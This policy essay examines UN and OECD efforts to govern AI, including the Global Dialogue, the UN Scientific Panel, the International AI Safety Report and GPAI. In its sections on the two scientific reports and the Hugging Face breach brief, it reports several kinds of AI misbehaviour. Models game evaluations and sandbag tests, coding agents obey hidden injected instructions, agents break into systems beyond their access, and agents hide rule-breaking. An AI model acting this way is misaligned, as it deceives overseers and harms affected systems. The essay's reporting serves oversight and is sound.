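Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can recommend action to states, but it can give orders only within the UN itself. In resolution 79/325 it could therefore create a forum, set its dates and tell the Secretary-General to staff it, but it could not oblige a government to test a model or even send a delegation. These legal limits apply even to unanimous resolutions.

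The Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and states disagree about whether it should have any part in governing AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* attributes the cautious wording of a Council statement on AI to that disagreement. In the statement, four countries urged others to "anticipate, assess and address emerging risks" but did not say who should govern the technology.

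The Assembly can also start negotiations on a binding treaty. It did this for cybercrime in 2019, and the resulting convention opened for signature six years later, in 2025, which is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI. In November 2023 the Assembly voted 125 to 48 to begin work on a tax convention that most rich countries opposed, and in early 2025 the United States walked out of the talks. A majority of states could likewise open negotiations on an AI treaty without American consent, but the treaty would not apply to American developers unless the United States joined it.

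### The Geneva session

The Dialogue first met on July 6 and 7, 2026. More than 4,200 participants came from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by three international lawyers. The UN now gives lower figures of over 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. Six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers attended. Companies, researchers and campaign groups also took part, and one of these non-government participants co-chaired each thematic discussion with a member state.

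Before the session, the organisers collected 1,532 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) notes that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most of the others put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Over 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

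People who write to the UN about AI are not a random sample, so their ranking of safety doesn't measure public opinion. The governments' ranking is more informative, because governments will decide what the Dialogue does next. It also makes sense given most governments' circumstances. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites ITU figures showing that more than 150 countries have none of the large computing hubs that AI work depends on. For a minister in one of those countries, being left without AI is a present problem, while loss of control over a frontier model is a possible event in another country. This suggests that even a UN body with real powers might use them to expand access to AI before addressing safety.

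Tanner and colleagues recorded that the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta described the United States as outside the Dialogue or at its edge, but it had not ruled out all cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported that a State Department official opposed global AI standards in June but saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms".

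The countries that did send ministers disagreed on basic things. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The lawyers at EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, or in the statements of Japan and Türkiye. Speakers often called for some coordination of rules but said very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The lawyers thought commitments were most likely on universal access to the technology.

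Some proposals were more concrete. Guterres announced a child safety pledge and a capacity-building network, and pressed for a global fund for AI. An online hub listed more than 350 voluntary commitments and initiatives submitted by governments and other groups.

Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would keep their own rules but make them compatible, so that a developer doesn't have to prove the same thing in thirty different ways. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), this could begin with shared terms, comparable categories of risk and a common way to report incidents. Because this work is dull and technical, it has a better chance of success than most of the proposals made in Geneva. It would also help with frontier risk, because two countries that mean different things by an "AI incident" can't tell whether they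 have had similar ones.

### What the co-chairs wrote down

The Dialogue does not negotiate a final text. Its two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary instead and published it on September 8. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do much for sustainable development, provided that governments weigh its benefits against its risks and help countries to build their own capacity as well as giving them access.
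- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to work on it together.

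These are the co-chairs' own observations, and no government has signed up to them. They are also very general. None of the four mentions frontier AI or loss of control, although the UN Scientific Panel had presented evidence on both in the same building. The last point is that governments agreed on the need to look for areas of agreement. In its full wording, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces, the co-chairs wrote that more cooperation was needed to "identify areas of possible convergence".

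The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). "Institutional forms" refers to whether the world needs a new body, a stronger version of an existing one or nothing more than talks. The Dialogue has not settled this question, and it is hard to see how a forum that works by consensus could, when the United States opposes global governance and states such as Panama are asking for an international framework.

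### From New York to the Compact review

Interest in AI at the UN has grown quickly since Geneva. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On September 23, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting specifically on frontier AI safety. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

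The second Dialogue will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. On October 16 the Assembly's president appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because, as well as running the meeting and writing a summary, they must hold consultations at which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The 193 governments can hardly agree on these priorities without negotiating, but the UN insists that the Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. The bargaining will therefore have to happen in separate meetings between diplomats, where the companies and campaign groups that spoke in Geneva may not be present.

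Whatever they agree will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The UN has said only that the review will take place during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and lasts a year. New York University's Center on International Cooperation dates the review to September 2027, while Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, expected it between October 2027 and August 2028. Two co-facilitators must first consult governments on how to run it, according to the UN's *Follow-up and review action 13*.

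At the review, states could renew the Dialogue as it is or let it produce a negotiated outcome. They could also launch talks on a legal instrument, Oweke wrote, or decide that the new bodies don't work and close them. The Dialogue is less secure than the Panel. The Panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, as participants noted in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised. Guterres, who has championed both, leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor cannot abolish a forum the Assembly created, as Chatham House pointed out, but could give it less attention.

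### Whether it is only talk

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, made the fullest case against the Dialogue, though they want to reform it rather than end it. They argued that researchers and affected communities have documented many of the harms under discussion for years, so a lack of places to discuss them is no longer the problem. The UN has no authority to turn the talk into obligations. They also thought that speakers in Geneva discussed harms but said little about who causes them, whether frontier companies or the governments that promote and deploy AI. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) made a related complaint, that the UN attends to the people who use AI and neglects oversight of those who supply it.

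There is also a complaint about procedure. Participants at a Geneva meeting that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise agreed that the UN had succeeded in creating platforms for exchange but had not been open about how people's contributions affect the results. There were 1,532 submissions and four very general conclusions, so it is difficult to trace the effect of any particular submission.

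Supporters mostly accept that the Dialogue has no power and defend it on other grounds. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the Group of 77, stressed legitimacy. Developing countries have spent decades trying to change tax and debt rules that richer countries wrote without them, and this time they want to be present from the start. Camelli and de Mooij conceded that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but saw the UN as the only place where every government can discuss these questions with companies and the public. Without this forum, however weak, there may be no universal forum at all, and the two superpowers and smaller groups such as the OECD and the G7 would write the rules.

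This is a good argument for the Dialogue's existence, but a weaker one for its importance to frontier AI. The United States and China matter most to any agreement on frontier guardrails, and they can talk to each other without going to Geneva. The Center on International Cooperation itself observed in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness that makes the process legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder. Chatham House expected the most useful results to come among countries other than the United States and China.

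Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the safety discussions in Geneva. Their article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, suggests how to get more out of the forum without new powers. It proposes a formal channel from the UN's scientists to its diplomats, who currently work on separate tracks. It also calls for a trust fund, like the IPCC's, to pay for poorer countries to take part. Both ideas are cheap, and the first might stop the next summary from omitting the risks that the scientists had just described.

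The other countries also have some power, because they are customers. Aneja and Gupta wanted the Dialogue to help governments demand more from AI companies through tools such as procurement standards and disclosure requirements. If a hundred governments refused to buy a model whose developer would not report serious incidents, the developer would have a commercial reason to report them, whatever its own government thought of global governance. Aviation standards work in a similar way. But the governments would have to agree on the condition and then stick to it, and in Geneva they asked for access to AI as soon as possible, which does not put them in a strong position to set terms.

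## How scientists assess AI risks for governments

The diplomats who met in Geneva could draw on two international assessments of AI, both less than six months old: the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the first report of the UN Scientific Panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Governments set up both because they disagreed about how dangerous frontier AI is and wanted a common account of the evidence. The scientists do not tell governments what to do in either report.

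### The report that began at Bletchley

Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before another summit. Because AI changes a lot in a year, the team also issued two short updates in October and November 2025, one on what AI systems could do and one on safeguards.

For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) followed a process more like a large academic review than a negotiation. A team of over 30 people wrote the chapters, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to advisers nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which make products the report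 assesses. The writers decided which comments to adopt, and Bengio had final responsibility for the report. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provided the staff.

A government supports the report by nominating an adviser, who gives technical feedback but can't veto any of the text. The nomination doesn't commit the government to the findings. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated someone, including China, India and Kenya, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The US government, which has the most authority over frontier developers, took part in the 2025 edition but isn't on the 2026 list, and it isn't clear why. American academics still helped to write the report.

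The second edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio's team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN Scientific Panel.

### How the UN chose its 40 scientists

The UN's selection was much more political. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). Guterres proposed 40 names on February 4, 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them eight days later for three-year terms.

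The United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 member states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", although the United States had let the resolution that created them pass six months earlier. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the Panel but accused its Russian member of a conflict of interest because of a management role at a state-owned bank.

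Despite the American vote, two of the Panel's 40 members are from the United States. Two are from China, and no country has more than two. The members come from 37 countries, and their expertise is much broader than frontier AI. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke pointed this out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and noted that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names two of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. During the negotiations, governments from all sides agreed that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies.

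There is a reasonable case for including people from industry. Private companies make nearly all frontier models, so a panel without industry members would know less about how these systems work, and four members out of 40 can't outvote the rest. But they may have a lot of influence over a technical passage that few other members are qualified to judge, and outsiders couldn't tell if they did.

Other scientific bodies deal with this through declarations of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, compared three of them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses them before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review them in confidence. In July 2026 the UN Scientific Panel had published none. It had named its donors, which were the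 governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but had not given the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and Dignum's group wrote that this was no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel. They wanted it to publish its members' interests and to have a committee that could make a member withdraw from a topic. These are cheap reforms, and it's hard to think of a good reason not to adopt them. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, as the article disclosed.)

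### What speed gains and what it costs

The UN Scientific Panel first met on March 3, 2026, and published its preliminary report on July 1. In between, its members held a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 meetings online. The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of reports. On that schedule, the UN panel would report in 2032 or 2033, mostly on models no longer in use.

The IPCC spends much of that time on review. For its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors had to answer more than 78,000 comments from experts and governments.

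| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Over 30 writers under a chair | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Hundreds of scientists, whom governments and observer organisations nominate |
| How long is a cycle? | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with thematic briefs in between | Six to seven years |
| What can governments do to the text? | Comment through their advisers | Nothing formally | Comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line |
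| Who sets the rules of procedure? | Britain, as host, published them in early 2024 | The founding resolution does not specify | All member governments together |

The UN Scientific Panel worked quickly, so it could use evidence that was only weeks old. For example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, but fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced AI models. Governments could read about this less than three months later.

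The text also shows signs of haste. The Panel described the change at Mozilla as a 1,000% surge, but its own figures imply a rise of at least 1,300%. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body of the report gives roughly 60% compared with 1940, and only for the United States. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous". None of these errors affects a conclusion about frontier risk, but a few hundred outside reviewers would probably have caught them. The Panel calls the report preliminary and plans to consult outside experts before its next annual report, for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

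The thematic briefs, which cover single topics between annual reports, get even less scrutiny. The Panel released the first in September 2026 as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it when they met in New York.

Governments also left the Panel's procedures vague. According to Oweke, who negotiated for the Group of 77, the bloc wanted governments to have some way to guide the Panel and more say in nominating its members. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the science. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a resolution that doesn't explain how the Panel should make its rules. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to "agree between themselves" on how to weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues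 were still asking for a published method.

They also asked whether governments could filter the Panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. The Panel has since answered that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This protects the science but weakens the report politically because, unlike an IPCC summary, it contains no sentence that a government has accepted. The United States, which voted against the Panel's members, can therefore ignore their work without contradicting anything it has accepted.

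The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes with dissenting opinions. The council could also amend the wording by a two-thirds majority, and would approve the final text by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority. No single country could then block a finding, as can happen when approval requires consensus. But a two-thirds majority could still rewrite one, and most countries want access to AI and have no frontier developers to regulate. The dissenting footnotes are the best part of the idea because they would give governments a reason to engage with the text without letting them change it.

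### What the two reports found

Both groups of scientists reported that AI was improving quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN Scientific Panel cited a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that researchers designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

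Their most important shared finding for governments is that tests may not reveal a model's dangerous abilities before its release. According to the Safety Report, models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The Panel added that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone instructed it to or on its own initiative. Even an inspector with full access to a model would need tests that work, so this is a problem for any future regulator as well as for today's voluntary arrangements.

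The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Failing to rule out this help is a much weaker result than showing that a model provides it. The UN Scientific Panel listed the subject among those on which it could not draw confident conclusions. It wrote that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood".

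The reports draw firmer conclusions about cyberattacks, which are already happening. The Safety Report relied on security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations. The Panel also looked at attacks on AI systems. Attackers hid instructions in documentation or code that widely used AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

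AI's contribution to AI research could make all of this happen faster. The Panel reported that developers now use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that AI agents beat human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours. The agents' success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel considered these results a lower bound because the models had improved since the tests. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, leaving less time to work out how to control it.

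The two reports reach different conclusions about loss of control, partly because of what happened between them and partly because they define it differently. In February, Bengio's team judged in the Safety Report that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, though they were improving in relevant areas. By September the UN Scientific Panel, with Bengio as co-chair, was warning that the main risk factors had come together in a real incident. The Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The Panel's brief uses a broader definition, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems before somebody stopped them, so the incident comes much closer to the Panel's definition. A minister who read only the two summaries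 could easily miss this difference and conclude that the scientists had changed their minds.

That minister cannot learn from either summary how likely the worst outcomes are. The IPCC uses a fixed scale on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The UN Scientific Panel wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and gave no odds. Bengio's team called three paths for AI up to 2030 plausible: progress could slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. Nobody has a good way to calculate these probabilities, so giving a number might make the scientists seem to know more than they do. Still, the scientists could have indicated which findings rest on many studies and which on one or two, as Tucker and colleagues recommended.

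### How much the agreement is worth

Agreement between the UN Scientific Panel and the Safety Report should add only a little confidence in their shared conclusions, because the two groups are not fully independent. Bengio leads one group and co-leads the other, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the claim that society depends largely on developers' goodwill for assurance that their models are safe.

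Both groups also use much of the same data. Tucker and Dignum's group observed that the Panel criticises developers for assessing their own models but relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and organisations close to them. The Panel did not explain how it had corrected for this. Scientists outside the companies often have no alternative, because they can't examine the models themselves. But if a company's figures are wrong, both reports will probably repeat the mistake.

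Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, and the reports have different strengths. The Safety Report covers frontier risk in more depth, while the Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and members from regions that rarely have a say in such work. The shared chair would matter less if the Panel published its disagreements, because readers could then see where the other 39 members differed from Bengio. The Panel's mandate is to document consensus and disagreement, but its first report presents a "broad consensus" and does not identify who dissented or about what.

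Tucker and Dignum's group also thought that the Panel gave too much prominence to catastrophic risk and too little to the everyday harms of existing AI, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. This criticism is less convincing, because four of the report's seven chapters on findings cover practical uses of AI, the economy, human rights and democracy, and culture and child safety. The Panel discussed mistranslations in Tigrinya that could kill a patient, and chatbots that encouraged suicidal teenagers. But it did not explain how it ranked its topics, so the complaint about method is fair.

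### The first brief and the question of blame

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, about two months after the incident. Its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), sets out three conditions for losing control of an AI system: the system has a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers did not intend; it is capable of pursuing that goal; and its environment allows it to. Bengio said that researchers had long warned about this combination and that it had now occurred in "a real system, not a laboratory".

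The Panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The Panel was more worried that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals that nobody gave them, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either. It looked for remedies in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which rely on incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but doubted that these would be enough for more capable agents.

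Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had treated a company's failure as a technical problem, concentrating on the model's faults and neglecting corporate liability, which existing law can already handle. Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar criticism of the July report in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The Panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and Salvaggio argued that this definition leaves out the people who build and train them. Governments that adopt it may write policies that also overlook those people.

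The critics' objection to the Panel's emphasis is reasonable, though the Panel did name poor security as the immediate lesson. The disagreement matters because the two explanations support different policies. If carelessness caused the breach, making the company pay in court will also make other companies more careful, and national law can address most of the problem. If ordinary training methods produce agents that pursue their own goals, a careful company could have the same accident, and governments would need rules about how developers train and contain their models. Both explanations could be true of the same incident. A similar breach at a developer with good security would be strong evidence for the Panel's view.

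The Panel's second subject was capacity-building, which China had urged it in February to treat as a "core issue". The Panel published a brief on the subject in November. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some less widely used languages. The finding about languages connects the priorities of the two camps in Geneva, because a country that lacks the means to test AI in its own languages may have weaker protection against misuse, even when it uses the same model as other countries.

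### Why the scientists make no recommendations

The resolution that created the Panel requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", following the IPCC's practice. Avoiding policy recommendations also protects the credibility of the Panel's findings. If it called for a global regulator, for instance, the United States could dismiss its findings on cyberattacks as lobbying. The choice between more safety and faster progress also depends on values, and governments have a better claim to make that choice than the Panel's 40 scientists.

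The Panel does not always keep to this. It wrote that rapid, coordinated international action on shared standards could reduce the risks, and that a UN-based platform was "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists. This will not persuade anyone in Washington who already suspects the UN of overreach, because a UN panel is favoring a larger role for the UN.

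Politicians can still draw the conclusions that the scientists leave out. When the report came out, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). But a government that prefers to wait can cite the same report's long list of gaps in the evidence.

### Whether assessments change policy

The best evidence on how scientific assessments affect policy comes from the environment. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations that led to the UN climate convention in 1992. After the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming, the British government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the country's emissions target, and in 2019 Parliament made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal requirement. Although the assessments influenced some laws, global greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990.

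Science had a larger effect on ozone policy. Parties to the Montreal Protocol must review their limits on harmful chemicals at least every four years using the latest scientific assessments, and they have tightened the limits repeatedly. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals made this easier. But the scientists also had a forum that had to consider their findings and had the power to act on them. The AI assessments go to summits and to the Global Dialogue, which have no such power.

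There is little evidence so far that the AI assessments have changed what any government does. The first Safety Report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, where leaders talked mostly about investment and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. A year later in New Delhi, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed the second edition with Bengio, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). This at least shows that ministers are interested. In Geneva, the co-chairs left the UN Scientific Panel's findings on loss of control out of their conclusions. Bengio attended the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI in September, two days after the Panel released its brief, but the meeting created no new duties for states or companies.

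The Safety Report may also influence policy through the people who worked on it. Its chair, Bengio, led one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. Some of the report's ideas probably reached the code through him, but nobody can separate the report's influence from his own.

Both groups of scientists admit that their evidence might come too late, a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may be unable to prevent the harm. Faster reports shorten the time between an event and a scientific account of it, which the Panel cut to about two months in the Hugging Face case. But no scientific panel can shorten the time governments then take to respond.

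Governments could decide in advance how to respond to an assessment. In a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted "if-then" commitments, in which a developer or government agrees beforehand to take a specific step if tests reveal a particular ability. An assessment could then trigger an agreed response instead of a new argument about whether to respond. The UN's advisers suggested something similar in 2024 when they listed developments that might justify a stronger institution, but they left the thresholds undefined. The Panel's members could help define those thresholds and report when AI had crossed one, but only governments can agree on the response.

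## What the Global Partnership on AI does

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, in December 2018, more than seven years before the UN appointed 40 scientists to its own AI panel. The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which opened in June 2020 as a group of governments that runs research projects and advises on policy. In 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work, which now includes a scheme in which AI companies publish reports on how they manage risk.

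### From a panel to a partnership

The United States was the last G7 country to agree to join GPAI. Officials in the first Trump administration feared that the new body would be bureaucratic, slow companies down and duplicate the OECD's work. They changed their minds in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, argued that democracies should work together to counter China's use of AI for surveillance and censorship. Kratsios later delivered the American refusal at the Security Council. That refusal is fairly consistent with his support for GPAI, which could not tell anyone what to do and did not have China as a member.

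Fourteen countries and the EU launched GPAI on June 15, 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Founding members included India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, so its membership extended beyond the G7 from the start.

The partnership's founders used the OECD AI Principles as a statement of what they had in common. OECD countries had adopted these in May 2019 as a non-binding recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results, and be robust, secure and safe, and the organisations behind it should be accountable. In June 2019 the G20 leaders, including China's, endorsed a version drawn from these principles, according to the OECD's history of them.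 A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, but it leaves open who decides when a system poses that risk.

### The first four years

Ministers met about once a year as a council. Outside experts from universities, companies and campaign groups did the work, in four working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris, funded by the Canadian and French governments, supported the experts, and a centre in Tokyo joined later. The OECD hosted a small secretariat. Reports came with a disclaimer that they did not necessarily represent the views of member governments.

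The GPAI project that came closest to frontier AI began as a study of how social media platforms recommend posts. Members of the responsible AI group, which Yoshua Bengio had initially co-chaired, ran the project and turned to AI-generated text after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 Bengio co-authored a proposal, led by the New Zealand-based computer scientist Alistair Knott, that no company should release a powerful text-generating model without also providing a reliable tool for detecting its output. The EU's AI Act, adopted the next year, has a similar rule, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. But the White House had already obtained promises about watermarking from American companies in July 2023, and many others were asking for similar measures, so GPAI can probably claim little more than to have contributed to the EU rule.

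Most of the other projects had little to do with frontier risk. By 2023 GPAI had grown to 28 countries and the EU, and its experts had written about climate change, biodiversity, pandemics, working conditions and intellectual property for small firms. Canada and France had first proposed GPAI for almost exactly the purpose of reporting on the dangers of advanced AI, and Britain was a founding member. Yet when governments at Bletchley wanted a scientific report on those dangers, they commissioned it from Bengio rather than GPAI.

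The Global Partnership on AI was weak partly because it had little money. Each member contributed €54,000 a year to the secretariat, so even if all 29 paid, it had less than €1.6 million a year. The centres depended on three national governments, which could change their priorities.

Its links to government were also weak. Experts could write what they liked because governments didn't have to approve their reports, but this also meant governments could take little notice of them. Meanwhile, the OECD ran a second network of AI experts, with six groups on subjects such as AI incidents and risk. Both networks advised many of the same governments, with support from staff in the same organisation.

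### The merger with the OECD

The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one broke down. *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (GPAI, 2024) gives no reason for the failure but describes what followed. Members extended the old agreement by six months and set up a working group of 18 countries, which proposed either keeping the same structure with a secretariat outside the OECD or merging. Members chose the merger in March 2024. Ministers received the final text on June 26 and had until June 28 to respond, with silence counting as approval.

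GPAI kept its name, and the new partnership included every OECD country as well as GPAI's existing members. At one member's request, the drafters added assurances that countries outside the OECD would have an equal say. Those countries do have an equal say over GPAI's projects, but GPAI's budget is ultimately part of the OECD's.

| Part of GPAI | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers, with senior figures from business, trade unions and civil society | Gives overall direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
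| Plenary | All member governments, with outside groups as observers | Approves reports, the work programme and new members, by consensus |
| Steering Group | Some of the governments, outside groups and the three centres | Prepares proposals but cannot decide anything |
| Expert Community | More than 500 specialists | Does research and gives technical advice |

The secretariat now begins a report by drafting an outline with the experts. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does. The secretariat then writes the full text, which the Plenary must approve by consensus before it can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos.

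This reconnected experts and governments but left the experts less free. As with the IPCC's summaries, governments find it harder to ignore a report they have approved, but any one of them can now hold it up. A GPAI paper that recommended strict guardrails on frontier models would need the consent of the United States. The UN Scientific Panel could publish the same evidence without that consent, because governments do not approve its findings. GPAI's experts can still release work that the Plenary has not approved, under a separate but related brand, after giving members three weeks to comment, but GPAI's budget does not fund it.

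The merger also made membership cheaper. Countries outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, and OECD members pay through their ordinary contributions. Only eight current members are outside the OECD, so their fees total about €160,000 a year, and the OECD's core budget covers most of the secretariat's costs.

### Who can join

A new member must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, be able to nominate competent experts, and show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Every existing member must also agree to its admission. The merged partnership began with 44 countries and the EU. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the number of countries to 46.

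Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy with no national elections, is an awkward addition. GPAI's ministers welcomed it in a statement that called expansion "on the basis of shared values" an important objective. There is a practical case for admitting a country that is spending heavily on data centres, but 44 governments agreed that it met the human rights condition, which suggests that they do not apply the condition very strictly.

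### What GPAI produced in 2026

The Council met in New Delhi on February 20, during the summit at which Kratsios repeated that refusal. The United States nevertheless remains a member of GPAI. In a summary by GPAI (2026), the co-chairs, from Singapore and South Korea, set out the year's main projects: better tracking of national AI policies, new data on compute and investment, more work on AI agents, a larger catalogue of tools for testing and managing AI, a study of AI in agriculture, and wider use of the company reports. They also planned an AI Policy Toolkit to help governments, including non-members, choose policies that suit them.

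The data on compute may be the most useful of these for frontier risk. Under any agreement that limits the training of large models, governments will need to know where the chips are, and at present they rely mostly on private estimates. The co-chairs, however, listed the data as part of GPAI's general evidence base and did not mention that use.

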